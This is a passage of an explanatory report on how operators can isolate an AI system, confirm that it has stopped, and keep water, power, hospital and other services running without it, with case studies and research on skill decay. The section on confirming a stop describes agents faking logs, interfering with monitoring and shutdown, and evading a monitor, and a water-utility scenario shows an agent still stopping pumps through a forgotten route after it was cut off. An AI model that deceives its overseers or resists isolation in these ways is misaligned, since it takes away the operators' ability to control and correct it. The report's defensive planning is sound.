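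Engineers could not reach the data centres remotely because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down. Many of their internal tools for investigating outages relied on the missing name servers. The company had to send people to the buildings, where strict security slowed both entry and changes to the equipment. Facebook had practised for large failures, including the loss of a whole region, but had never rehearsed losing this network. Janardhan thought the security was worth the slower recovery.

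An operator that cuts a network to isolate an AI system could also cut off its own staff, because the console for disabling accounts, the contact list, the internet telephones and the electronic door locks may all use that network. Before relying on this method, staff need to find out which of these would still work without the network, and keep a printed inventory, a telephone on another network and a physical key for the rest. The only convincing way to find out is to disconnect the network at a quiet time and try them.

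### Evidence that the system has stopped

Before the 2002 Mississippi explosion, staff believed a column was isolated, but nobody had checked. Crews can make the same mistake with an AI system, because one that has stopped looks the same on a screen as one waiting for its next task. A status page may show "stopped" because the program has received the order to stop, even if it is still running, or because the page has lost its connection.

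Evidence that the system has stopped should come from somewhere the AI cannot write to. In the Brown scenario, the agent supplies the firm with false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Some real models have interfered with attempts to monitor them or shut them down. LawAI (2026) notes that by late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. Most faults in a water utility or a hospital will be more ordinary, but a crew cannot easily tell during an incident which kind of fault it has.

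A separate monitor that reports nothing doesn't prove that the system has stopped either. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Twenty of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. The attacks were designed to be hard to detect, and newer monitors may do better, but the result is a reason to look at the equipment directly.

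Useful evidence includes a pump controller's own record of who sent each command, the reading on a flow meter, a count of the traffic on a network cable and the provider's record of requests. The evidence has to match the claim. A flow meter can show that the pumps are working properly, which matters most to the service, but it can't show that the model has stopped computing. A fall in electricity demand can't show that either. On the evening of 10 July 2024, 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand disappeared from the Virginia grid while the computers kept running on batteries and diesel.

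Checking that an AI has been cut off by waiting to see whether anything happens takes longer than people expect. If an AI that is still connected sends commands at random, ten minutes apart on average, the chance that it sends none in *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/10). That chance is 37 per cent after ten minutes, 5 per cent after half an hour and 1 per cent after about 46 minutes. An AI that acts once a day could send nothing for the crew's whole shift.

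A deliberate test is quicker. An engineer signs in with the AI's own account, tries to send a harmless command and checks that the controller rejects it. Maintenance workers similarly lock a machine's switch in the off position, then press the start button to make sure that nothing moves. The engineer has to repeat the test for each route, and it doesn't cover routes that nobody has listed.

### A water utility with four routes to its pumps

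An imaginary water utility uses an AI agent to fill a hilltop reservoir at night, when electricity is cheap. At 2:10 a.m. the reservoir is at 35 per cent and falling by 6 percentage points an hour, but the agent is keeping the pumps off. The higher streets will lose pressure if the level drops below 20 per cent, so the crew has two and a half hours to act. The shift supervisor has written authority to isolate the agent.

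The inventory lists three routes. The agent starts and stops pumps through an account on the control system. It also writes a pumping schedule that the control system reads every 15 minutes, and it can message the on-call technician to ask for pumps to be switched by hand. A fourth route, missing from the inventory, runs through a mobile-data modem that a contractor installed at the pumping station to test the agent and never removed.

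The supervisor disables the account and ends its open session. An engineer replaces the agent's schedule with last month's, since the control system would otherwise follow the bad one until morning. The supervisor then phones the technician, who agrees to ignore the agent's messages. By 2:20 the agent's status page shows "disconnected", and the crew restart the pumps from the control room.

At 2:34 the pumps stop again. Somebody on the crew is watching the pump controller's command record, which shows a stop order from an address that nobody recognises. A crew that trusted the status page might instead have suspected an electrical fault and sent for an electrician. The crew has cut three of the four routes, but the agent still has as much control over the pumps as it had at 2:10.

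The contractor is not answering the phone, so finding the modem could take hours. The supervisor decides to cut the system off at the pumps instead. The technician drives to the station, arrives at 3:05 and turns the selector on each pump from "remote" to "local", so that the pumps respond only to the buttons on their own panels. She starts them. The control room sends a stop command as a test, and the pumps keep running. The reservoir is at about 30 per cent, which leaves more than an hour and a half to spare.

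The selector has also disconnected the control room. Until somebody finds and removes the modem, the technician has to stay at the station and work the pumps herself while a colleague reads her the reservoir level over the phone. The utility can manage that for one night at one station if she remembers how, but it would need twelve technicians if the agent ran twelve stations.

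## Running the service without the AI system

If nobody at the imaginary water utility could work the pumps by hand, the supervisor would have to choose between leaving a faulty agent in control and letting the higher streets lose water. Many supervisors would wait and hope the agent recovered.

The more of the service a fallback can carry, the lower the threshold for ordering a stop. Suppose a service is worth £20,000 an hour, a stop lasts ten hours and a real fault would cost £1 million. With no fallback, a needless stop costs £200,000, and staff should stop the AI only if the chance of a real fault is above about 17 per cent. If the fallback can carry 80 per cent of the service, a needless stop costs £40,000 and the threshold drops to about 4 per cent, so staff can act on a suspicion.

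This assumes the fallback lasts the full ten hours. A crew that can run a plant by hand until morning may be exhausted by the third day, which is one reason to test a fallback over 72 hours rather than one shift.

### Four kinds of fallback

*Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a legal article from the north-east England process-industry group NEPIC, suggests that businesses prepare to switch to another AI provider, fall back on traditional technology or use manual workarounds. An operator can also offer a reduced service until the AI system is running again. Each option needs different preparation.

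| Fallback | Staff | Tools | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | Enough people on every shift who have done the job recently | Hand controls, local gauges, and phones that work without the main network | Printed procedures, current settings, and a list of jobs the AI left unfinished |
| Rule-based software | Someone who can start it and adjust its settings | The older program, still installed and connected to the sensors | Settings that match the equipment as it is now |
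| Another model | Engineers who can redirect requests and check the results | A working account and connections tested in advance | Every place the first model is used, and which model did what after the switch |
| Reduced service | Someone with authority to decide who goes without | A way to turn off parts of the service separately | An agreed order of priority, and a list of postponed work |

Manual work depends least on other technology, but it is slow and takes a lot of people. It is also easy to overlook the records those people will need. If the AI stops in the middle of a shift, whoever takes over has to know which orders it has already placed or which patients it has already contacted. NEPIC gives the example of an accountancy practice whose AI agent takes on new clients, runs compliance checks and enters their details in the billing system. The practice might tolerate losing the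 agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous.

Rule-based software follows fixed instructions written by engineers. It can keep up with a fast process, and staff can predict what it will do. But it goes out of date if nobody maintains it, for instance when engineers replace a pump and update only the AI. It was also never good enough for some jobs. For example, conventional automation could not control the two valves at Yokkaichi.

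Another model is often the quickest replacement, if engineers have already tested it on the job. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their validation procedures, data restrictions, promises to customers and industry rules before redirecting work. Whether a replacement will work also depends on why the first model was stopped. If an attacker is feeding the first model false sensor readings, a second model will receive them too. An earlier model from the same provider may have the same defect, and it will also become unavailable if the provider's whole service fails.

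Reduced service is the only option that is nearly always available, although it leaves somebody worse off. A hospital can postpone planned operations, and a factory can make one product instead of five. The order of priority is much easier to agree on before an emergency than during one.

### The night Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went away

On 12 June 2026, customers around the world had to replace a model in one evening. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time to suspend access for all foreign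 nationals. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under its export controls, and that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The models were withdrawn because of a legal order; neither had escaped control or malfunctioned in a customer's service. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that less capable models could do the same. *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, defended the order and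 said the bypass raised serious national security concerns. The withdrawal is therefore good evidence of what customers do when a model becomes unavailable, but it doesn't show that anyone can detect or stop a misbehaving model.

The software developer Simon Willison timed the cut-off with a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The model was still replying at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time and was unavailable by 9:59, more than four and a half hours after the order arrived (Willison, 2026). Anthropic was responding to a government letter, so the delay does not measure how fast it could stop a model in an emergency. The error message told Willison to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not cover.

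Some of the customers who lost access had been using the models through another company. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), on the outage-notice site IsDown, reproduces a notice from Amazon's cloud service saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, and left the other Claude models running. An operator could therefore lose the model even without a contract with Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig recommends looking for these indirect connections, and for software that automatically adopts the newest model.

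The customer was unlikely to be compensated. NEPIC quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which allow the company to suspend a service that the law prohibits and which exclude liability for the customer's losses. Hosting the model in Britain would not have protected the service, because a provider can shut it down from abroad.

The US government approved the return of Mythos to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, after 19 days.

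### What developers used for those 19 days

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) has the best figures on what customers used while Fable was suspended. It followed 297 software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub who had all used Fable during its first three days. While Fable was available, 82.3 per cent of the code changes they proposed with Claude's help listed it as the model. During the suspension, 74.6 per cent listed Opus 4.8 and 0.9 per cent listed Fable.

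The Fable users' work barely changed during the suspension. Hua measured the share of proposed changes that became part of a project within seven days and compared these developers with 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable. Access to Fable raised the share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so access may have had no effect. Counting all their work, the Fable users proposed 4.8 changes a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Once Fable returned, they used it for only 26.9 per cent of their changes with a named model.

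This was close to the easiest test of a fallback. The developers had relied on Fable for only three days, too short a time to forget how to work without it, and they could replace it by choosing another model from a menu. In a sample of the changes, authors had approved 95 per cent of the merges themselves, so the measure mostly reflects developers' satisfaction with their own work. Nobody has published comparable figures for a hospital or a utility. According to Willing, the British MP Alistair Carns wrote that hospitals in Britain had been piloting the model, but it was only three days old, so the pilots can't have gone very far.

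The fallback also came from the same company as the model it replaced. If the order had covered every Claude model, developers would have needed an account with another provider. Opus 4.8 remained available, but a sudden rush of users could have overloaded it. IsDown (2026) lists errors on Opus 4.8 about 75 minutes after the notice of the suspension. The model had similar trouble earlier that week, so the rush may not have caused these errors, but operators should ask how many other customers plan to switch to the same fallback at the same time.

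### Ukraine: six hours without power, two months by hand

On 23 December 2015, hackers attacked three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. The attack did not involve AI, but it forced the companies to work without their remote controls, and no other software was ready to take over. The attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). At one company, control-room staff noticed the cursors on their screens moving on their own to open the breakers.

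The attackers also tried to prevent a quick recovery. They damaged the devices that connected the control centres to the substations, wiped computers and scheduled the backup power for some data centres and telephone systems to shut off. Thousands of automated calls blocked one company's call centre. Staff took the control systems offline, and engineers travelled to the substations to work the breakers by hand. They restored power within six hours.

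The equipment's age helped, because the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls (Behr and Sobczak, 2016, *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*). Engineers at a fully digital substation might have had to wait for replacement parts. The companies also still had people who could use the old controls, though published accounts credit the equipment and include no figures on the engineers' age or training.

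More than two months after restoring power, the companies were still running the substations by hand because they could not operate the breakers remotely. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training organisation SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, notes that the companies' operations remained constrained after the supply returned. Another large fault would have needed engineers who were already busy at the substations.

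SANS and E-ISAC recommend that companies decide how many spare communication devices to keep, prepare to run parts of a network separately during repairs, and rehearse cutting off remote access. All three steps apply to an operator that expects to isolate an AI. The operator's crews may then have to work by hand for months.

### Norsk Hydro and hospitals on paper

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, had to work without most of its computers in March 2019. Ransomware, a program that locks files until the victim pays, had spread through its network, and the company refused to pay. Joe Tidy reported for the BBC that staff used pen and paper, and that retired workers returned to some plants to help run production lines manually. Other lines had to stop. The division that presses aluminium into shapes made about half its normal output in the first days. A week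 after the attack, it was back to between 70 and 80 per cent, except for a unit making building products, which was still almost at a standstill.

Norsk Hydro could fall back on retired workers without having paid for this in advance. They could help because they had once run the lines without the computers and were still alive, nearby and willing. An operator that installs AI today may have such people for another ten or fifteen years. After that, retirees who come back will have spent their careers supervising the AI.

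Some hospital doctors have never learned to work with paper records. After a cyberattack in October 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center lost its electronic records for nearly a month and had to teach younger doctors to write paper orders for the first time. Most record outages last only hours, but those can cause harm too. In a 2018 study, Larsen and colleagues searched 80,381 safety reports from US healthcare and found 76 about incidents during outages. Almost half involved laboratory tests, where staff can easily attach a result to the wrong patient or fail to pass it on. In 46 per cent of the 76 reports, staff had not followed the outage procedure or did not have one. Staff choose what to report, so these figures cannot show how often outages harm patients.

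Longer disruption appears to be more dangerous. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in 2023 that US hospitals hit by ransomware treated roughly a fifth fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among older patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. Ransomware can disable laboratories and telephones as well as records, so losing an AI system alone would probably do less damage. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that a ward can safely return to paper just because it used paper twenty years ago.

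### Waymo: cars that stopped in the road

An AI system can fail by stopping. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a blackout that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis there are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many cars asked for help at about the same time that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company suspended its service and resumed it the next day.

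Stopping when uncertain is reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but it is unsafe at a busy junction, where the car can block a bus or a fire engine. The fallback also relied on a small group of people who could help only a few of the fleet's cars at once.

The delay grows quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose remote staff can handle 20 requests a minute and 50 arrive. The queue grows by 30 a minute, so after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting and the next one will wait 15 minutes. Answering each request a little faster would not help much. Waymo needed far fewer requests or far more people, and it would not have time to hire them during a blackout.

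A deliberate shutdown of the whole fleet could cause the same problem if it stops every car where it is, leaving hundreds in traffic with nobody inside to drive them away. A better shutdown would have the cars take no new passengers, pull over somewhere suitable and then stop. That takes longer and relies on the driving software still working, so the company also needs a way to stop a dangerous car immediately and people who can go and move it. Operators of cranes, drones and warehouse robots also need to distinguish between an orderly shutdown and an immediate stop.

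### When no affordable staff could do the work

The people who took over in Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro were doing work that people had done before. AI will increasingly do work that was never manual, or that has grown far beyond what people could manage. The number of people a manual fallback needs at one time is roughly

people needed = decisions per hour × minutes per decision ÷ 60

At Yokkaichi, staff adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, or eight adjustments an hour. If each took two minutes, one person could easily do the job. An AI that makes one adjustment a second makes 3,600 an hour. If each took a person half a minute, replacing the AI would take 30 people at once, or about 150 on the payroll to cover every hour of the week. No company would employ that many people to wait for a fault. If the process needs a response within a second, people would be too slow to run it, however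 many were employed.

Competition makes this worse because much of the saving from AI comes from employing fewer people. An operator that keeps a full reserve crew gives up that saving while its rivals do not. Equipment makers may also leave out manual controls that customers no longer ask for. Eventually a manager could have the authority and a working switch to stop the AI, but be unable to use it without intolerable disruption to the service.

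This argument is right about matching the AI's full output by hand, but a fallback seldom has to do everything the AI did. The water utility's agent saves money by pumping when electricity is cheap. Even with too few technicians for its twelve stations, the utility could fit each reservoir with a simple level switch that starts the pumps when the water is low. Its electricity bill would rise, but customers would still have water. Whether a reduced service is enough depends on whether the AI makes the service cheaper or makes it possible at all. In many industrial uses today, including the column at Yokkaichi, the AI makes the service cheaper.

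When people cannot provide a service without AI, the fallback has to be another machine. Some fighter aircraft are unstable by design, and no pilot could keep them in the air without a flight computer, so engineers install several. An operator can likewise keep a second AI system ready, preferably from another provider, on other servers and with its own sensors. Staff then need to recognise the fault and switch over, which takes much less skill than doing the job themselves. But a second system gives less protection if it shares weaknesses with the first. One export order could make two American models unavailable, and models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. Keeping the second system tested and up to date also costs money every year.

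The last option is to give the AI less of the work. NEPIC advises businesses to use AI in critical processes only where a shutdown could not have serious consequences. It also suggests considering older models, which often do the job just as well and are less likely to be ordered shut down. Applied strictly, the first rule would exclude some valuable systems that have a good backup machine. It would be more practical for the operator to decide, before the AI takes over a job, what minimum service the public needs and how long staff must be able to provide it without the AI. If a trial shows that they can't, the operator would keep the old controls and the people who know how to use them until something else can provide that service.

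## How fast unused emergency skills fade

A crew that can run a plant without its AI this year may not be able to in three years. Staff can lose two abilities. One is isolating the AI, which requires knowing which account to disable, which selector to turn and whom to phone. Nobody does this in an ordinary week, so people learn it in training and forget it unless they practise. The other is running the service by hand, which staff did on every shift until the AI took over. A short drill can refresh the isolation procedure, but staff probably need hours of real work to stay good at running the service by hand.

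### Measuring the loss

Most studies of skill decay train people to a set standard, leave them without practice for a time and then test them again. Because studies use different measures, such as errors or seconds, reviewers convert the results to a common scale called an effect size, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). If a crew averages 80 points in a drill straight after training, with a standard deviation of 10, and 70 points a year later, the effect size is −1. The average crew member now scores lower than 84 per cent of the crew did straight after training.

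The first attempt after a gap matters most, because people relearn quickly. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes a psychologist who taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for two years and then retrained in 11 days. Many studies report only an average over several attempts, which hides a poor start. This may partly explain why people did better after the gap than before it in 378 of the 1,352 results Tatel collected.

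Quick relearning helps if a crew has to work by hand for two months, as the Ukrainian electricity companies did. It helps much less when a reservoir is emptying or a column is overheating, because the crew may get only one attempt.

### What the reviews found

The best-known review, by Arthur and colleagues (1998), drew on 189 measurements from 53 articles. Tatel sets out its results for 178 measurements.

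| Time without practice | Measurements | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | None |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

Losses were generally larger after longer gaps, but they don't rise steadily because each row covers different studies of different tasks. Half of the measurements came from gaps of a week or less, and only three came from gaps of more than a year. Tatel elsewhere gives a loss of 1.40 for gaps of more than a year. The review's evidence is therefore weakest for the long gaps that matter most to an operator whose AI rarely fails.

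Arthur and colleagues found that skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones, with average losses of 1.15 and 0.75 standard deviations. Accuracy fell by 1.02 standard deviations and speed by only 0.33. An out-of-practice crew may therefore work quickly but make mistakes, so drills need to record errors as well as time.

A later review, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered only training relevant to organisations. It found a smaller average loss of 0.38 across 111 results and no clear straight-line relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

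Tatel looked only at skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube or flying a simulator. He first repeated the 1998 analysis by Arthur and colleagues on studies from the same period. Accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations within a week, compared with about 1 in the original, which had included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables that people may forget especially fast. Isolating an AI system falls between these two kinds of task, since the physical actions are easy but staff have to remember which ones to take.

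The published version of this work, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), used 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without regular use, people lost half of what training had gained them in about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. The dissertation gives a simple forgetting curve for accuracy, where *t* is the number of months since training:

loss in standard deviations ≈ 0.25 + 0.08*t*

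The predicted loss is about 0.7 standard deviations after six months and 1.2 after a year. If 90 per cent of a crew meet the standard after training, and their scores follow a bell curve with a constant spread, about 71 per cent would still meet it after six months and 54 per cent after a year.

A straight line can only be an approximation, because it would eventually put trained people below people who were never trained. It is also a poor guide to any particular task, since the length of the gap explained only about 14 per cent of the variation in accuracy results. Only 14 of the 493 gaps in the main analysis were longer than a year. Skill at real-world tasks faded more slowly than skill at laboratory tasks, so the average may be too pessimistic for a control room, but relearning during the tests may have hidden some of the loss. Occasional chances to use the skill slowed the decline in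 accuracy.

### How often people need to practise

Resuscitation is a useful comparison because many health workers rarely do it but have to get it right at once. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned people to practise chest compressions every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. At each session they made up to three two-minute attempts on a manikin, with a screen and a coach to correct them, and stopped early if they reached an "excellent" standard. This meant that at least 90 per cent of compressions had the right depth and rate and let the chest recoil fully. A year later, the researchers tested the 167 participants included in the analysis.

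| Practice schedule | Share who reached the standard at one year |
|---|---|
| Every month | 58% |
| Every 3 months | 26% |
| Every 6 months | 21% |
| Every 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice was clearly better than the other schedules. But people who practised monthly also had more sessions, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from shorter gaps and how much from more practice. Even with monthly practice, 42 per cent did not meet the standard.

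Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between practising every three months and every six months, and concluded that every six months might be enough. Average overall scores were about 96 and 95 per cent. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies measured success. A group can have a high average score even if many of its members fall just short of a strict standard. An operator should therefore decide what counts as a pass before choosing a practice interval. For an isolation procedure, the standard has to be strict, because a crew that cuts three of four routes has not isolated the AI.

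Frequent short training sessions may also help people work together. *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training versus annual full-day training* followed 35 ambulance staff for a year. In a simulated resuscitation, those who had short, frequent sessions scored 4.7 out of 5, while those who had one full day of training a year scored 4.2. The gap was widest for non-technical skills, such as communicating and sharing out tasks, where the scores were 4.8 and 3.9. A night shift also needs these skills when one person is disabling accounts and another is driving to a pumping station.

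Practice takes staff time, and people may stop turning up. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining in child resuscitation, found no agreement on the best interval between sessions. It reports that as little as two minutes of practice a month may help, but that frequent sessions can lead to high dropout. All the trials it reviewed used simulated patients, so they show how well people keep a skill but give only indirect evidence of how they would perform in a real emergency.

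### Rating an isolation procedure

No study appears to have measured how quickly people forget how to stop an AI system. The US Army faced a similar gap in the 1980s. It could not test forgetting on each of its thousands of tasks, so it paid for a method that predicts forgetting from a task's features. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) lists ten questions for people who know the task well. Each answer earns points, and a table converts the total into the share of trained people who could still do the task after a given time without practice.

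The questions ask about:

- whether there is a written or memorised aid, and how good it is
- the number of steps, whether they have a fixed order, and whether each shows that it has worked
- the time limit
- how much thinking the task needs
- how many facts people must remember, and how difficult those facts are
- how much manual skill the task needs.

The imaginary water utility could use this method to rate its isolation procedure. Suppose the procedure has nine steps, from disabling the agent's account to sending a test command to the pumps. Some steps have a fixed order, and only a few give a clear sign that they have worked. Most people can meet the drill's time limit, and the thinking is simple once somebody has ordered the stop. Without a printed card, staff have to remember four to eight facts, such as account names and the location of the schedule file, and some of these are fairly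 complicated.

| Feature | Points without a card | Points with an excellent card |
|---|---|---|
| Aid and its quality | 0 | 57 |
| Nine steps | 12 | Skipped |
| Mixed order | 0 | Skipped |
| Few steps confirm themselves | 11 | Skipped |
| Easy time limit | 35 | 35 |
| Simple thinking | 28 | 28 |
| Number of facts to remember | 13 | 20 |
| Difficulty of the facts | 12 | 34 |
| Little manual skill | 0 | 0 |
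| Total | 111 | 174 |

An excellent card lets a typical person complete the task correctly with no other help, so the method skips the questions about steps. *Personnel and Training Evaluation for the M270A1 Fire Control System* (Savick, 2002) reproduces the Army's conversion tables. The predictions below are based on the closest score in those tables and on the assumption that the utility wants at least 80 per cent of trained staff to be able to isolate the agent at any time.

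| Version of the procedure | Score | Still able after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | Longest practice interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent card | 174 | 97% | 92% | 85% | 8 months |
| Excellent card, but a time limit that is hard to meet | 139 | 77% | 46% | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Out-of-date card | 114 | 59% | 20% | 4% | 1 week |
| No card | 111 | 54% | 16% | 2% | 1 week |

With a good card, the utility could run the drill every eight months. Without one, it would need weekly drills, which few utilities would keep up. Writing the card and keeping it accurate is probably the cheapest improvement available. A card helps less when staff have only a few minutes to finish, which is another reason to install equipment that gives them more time, such as the simple level switches on the reservoirs.

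Rating the whole procedure is important. Savick applied the method to the computer that controls a rocket launcher, where a single task might be pressing one button. The method predicted that soldiers would remember 55 per cent of these small tasks perfectly for a year. But it gave very low scores to the complete jobs, some of which had more than 70 parts, and predicted that at best 22 per cent of soldiers could still carry out any of the five main control jobs after a month without practice. Savick recommended on-screen prompts and a built-in checklist.

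The Army checked its predictions by training about 140 artillery soldiers on 22 tasks and testing them at two-month intervals (Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues, 1985, *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills*). The correlation between predicted and actual performance was about 0.9, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so the method was good at identifying which tasks soldiers would forget fastest. The predicted percentages could still have been wrong, because predictions that were all 15 points too high could have the same correlation.

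The method also seems to conflict with the newer reviews. It gives fewer points to tasks with more steps, while Tatel found that people's accuracy declined more slowly on tasks with more components. Real-world tasks were more complex than laboratory ones in his data, so complexity may not have caused the slower decline. The studies also used different measures. Soldiers passed only if they made no errors, so forgetting one step in a long task was enough to fail, though it would barely change an average score.

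For an AI system, the predictions cover only the steps for cutting it off and confirming that it has stopped. They don't cover whether the utility's staff would notice the fault or dare to order the stop. The Army's tasks also stayed the same between training and testing, while a software update could move the setting that staff learned to find.

The utility should therefore treat eight months as a first guess and correct it using its own drills. The Army's table follows a simple pattern in which the same fraction of the people who can still do the task forget it each month:

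share still able after *t* months = *r*^*t*

Here *r* is the share of people who can still do the task after one month. For a score of 140, *r* is 0.77, so the share after three months is 0.77³, or 46 per cent, as in the table. If only 60 per cent of the utility's staff pass their first drill after eight months, the longest interval between drills that keeps 80 per cent able to pass is 8 × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.6, or about three and a half months. The pass rate has to count each person's first attempt, before any coaching.

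The utility can also stagger the drills, because a crew whose members all practise in the same week is at its worst just before the next drill. If the two technicians on a shift practise four months apart, one of them will always have practised within the past four months.

### When a machine does the everyday work

A good card can help a technician isolate an agent, but she can't learn from it how to run a difficult process whose conditions keep changing. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes this skill both scarcer and more important. Designers automate the work they can and leave people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. These people get little practice at the work, but they need more skill than before because the work is harder than usual when something has gone wrong.

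Bainbridge also pointed out that a person taking over has to know what the process is currently doing. Staff who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Somebody who takes over from an AI in an emergency may not have that time. She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills from their years of manual work, and that later generations won't have those skills.

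Her paper is an argument with few measurements, so it doesn't show how quickly the skill fades. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered from the flight while the automation was on.

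Casner and colleagues tested only sixteen pilots and had no scores from before the pilots began using automation, so the study shows where they were weak but doesn't prove that automation was the cause. Still, it fits the finding of Arthur and colleagues that skill at mental tasks fades more than skill at physical ones. Staff at Yokkaichi would probably remember for years how to change a valve setting, but their ability to judge how far to move the valve when heavy rain cools the column is more likely to fade. A drill that only checks whether they can switch to manual control would not test that judgment.

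The 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues is more direct evidence about AI. It used records from four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

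The fall may have had other causes, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI over the whole period. The centres also became much busier, going from 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived to 1,382 in the three months after, counting those with and without it. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the earlier rate without AI. If lost skill were the only cause, the AI should have made up for at least part of it, so the patients or working conditions had probably changed as well.

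Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and searched less carefully when it was off. Either would be a problem for an operator that switches off its AI, but staff might recover from a lapse of attention within hours, while a lost skill could take weeks of practice to rebuild. The study doesn't show which happened, but it does justify measuring, from the first months of use, how well staff perform without the AI.

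Bainbridge suggested that staff take manual control for a short period on every shift or, if this was impractical, practise on a simulator. The cost may be modest. If five crews at Yokkaichi each ran the column by hand for two hours a month, that would be 10 hours out of about 730. Because the AI cuts steam use by 40 per cent, manual control uses about two-thirds more steam, so the practice would raise the month's steam bill by just under 1 per cent. Staff would have to start at quiet times and later include bad weather, because keeping a column steady in calm conditions exercises little of the judgement they need.

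While the AI is running, staff could also write down what they would do next and compare it with what the AI does. This takes very little effort and may keep them paying attention to the process. Nobody appears to have tested whether it preserves the skill, and staff might simply learn to copy the AI's mistakes. It would therefore be more useful in addition to hours of manual control than as a replacement for them.

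### How an organisation forgets

An organisation can lose a skill without anyone forgetting it, because the people who have it leave. Suppose a plant replaces a tenth of its control-room staff each year, and recruits learn to run the process only with the AI. The share of staff who have worked without the AI falls to 66 per cent after four years and 35 per cent after ten. If two people are on duty at that point, there is a 42 per cent chance that neither has ever run the process by hand. In practice, the loss may come sooner if the experienced staff are close to retirement, as some were at Yokkaichi.

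Training records can hide the loss of skill. They may show that everyone has completed the course, but not how long ago or whether they have used the skill since. Savick noted that some newly trained launcher crews would not touch the equipment for a year or more because of where the Army sent them. An operator could similarly train twelve people to isolate its AI and then move eight of them to other jobs. The operator needs to count the trained people on each shift, including nights and holidays.

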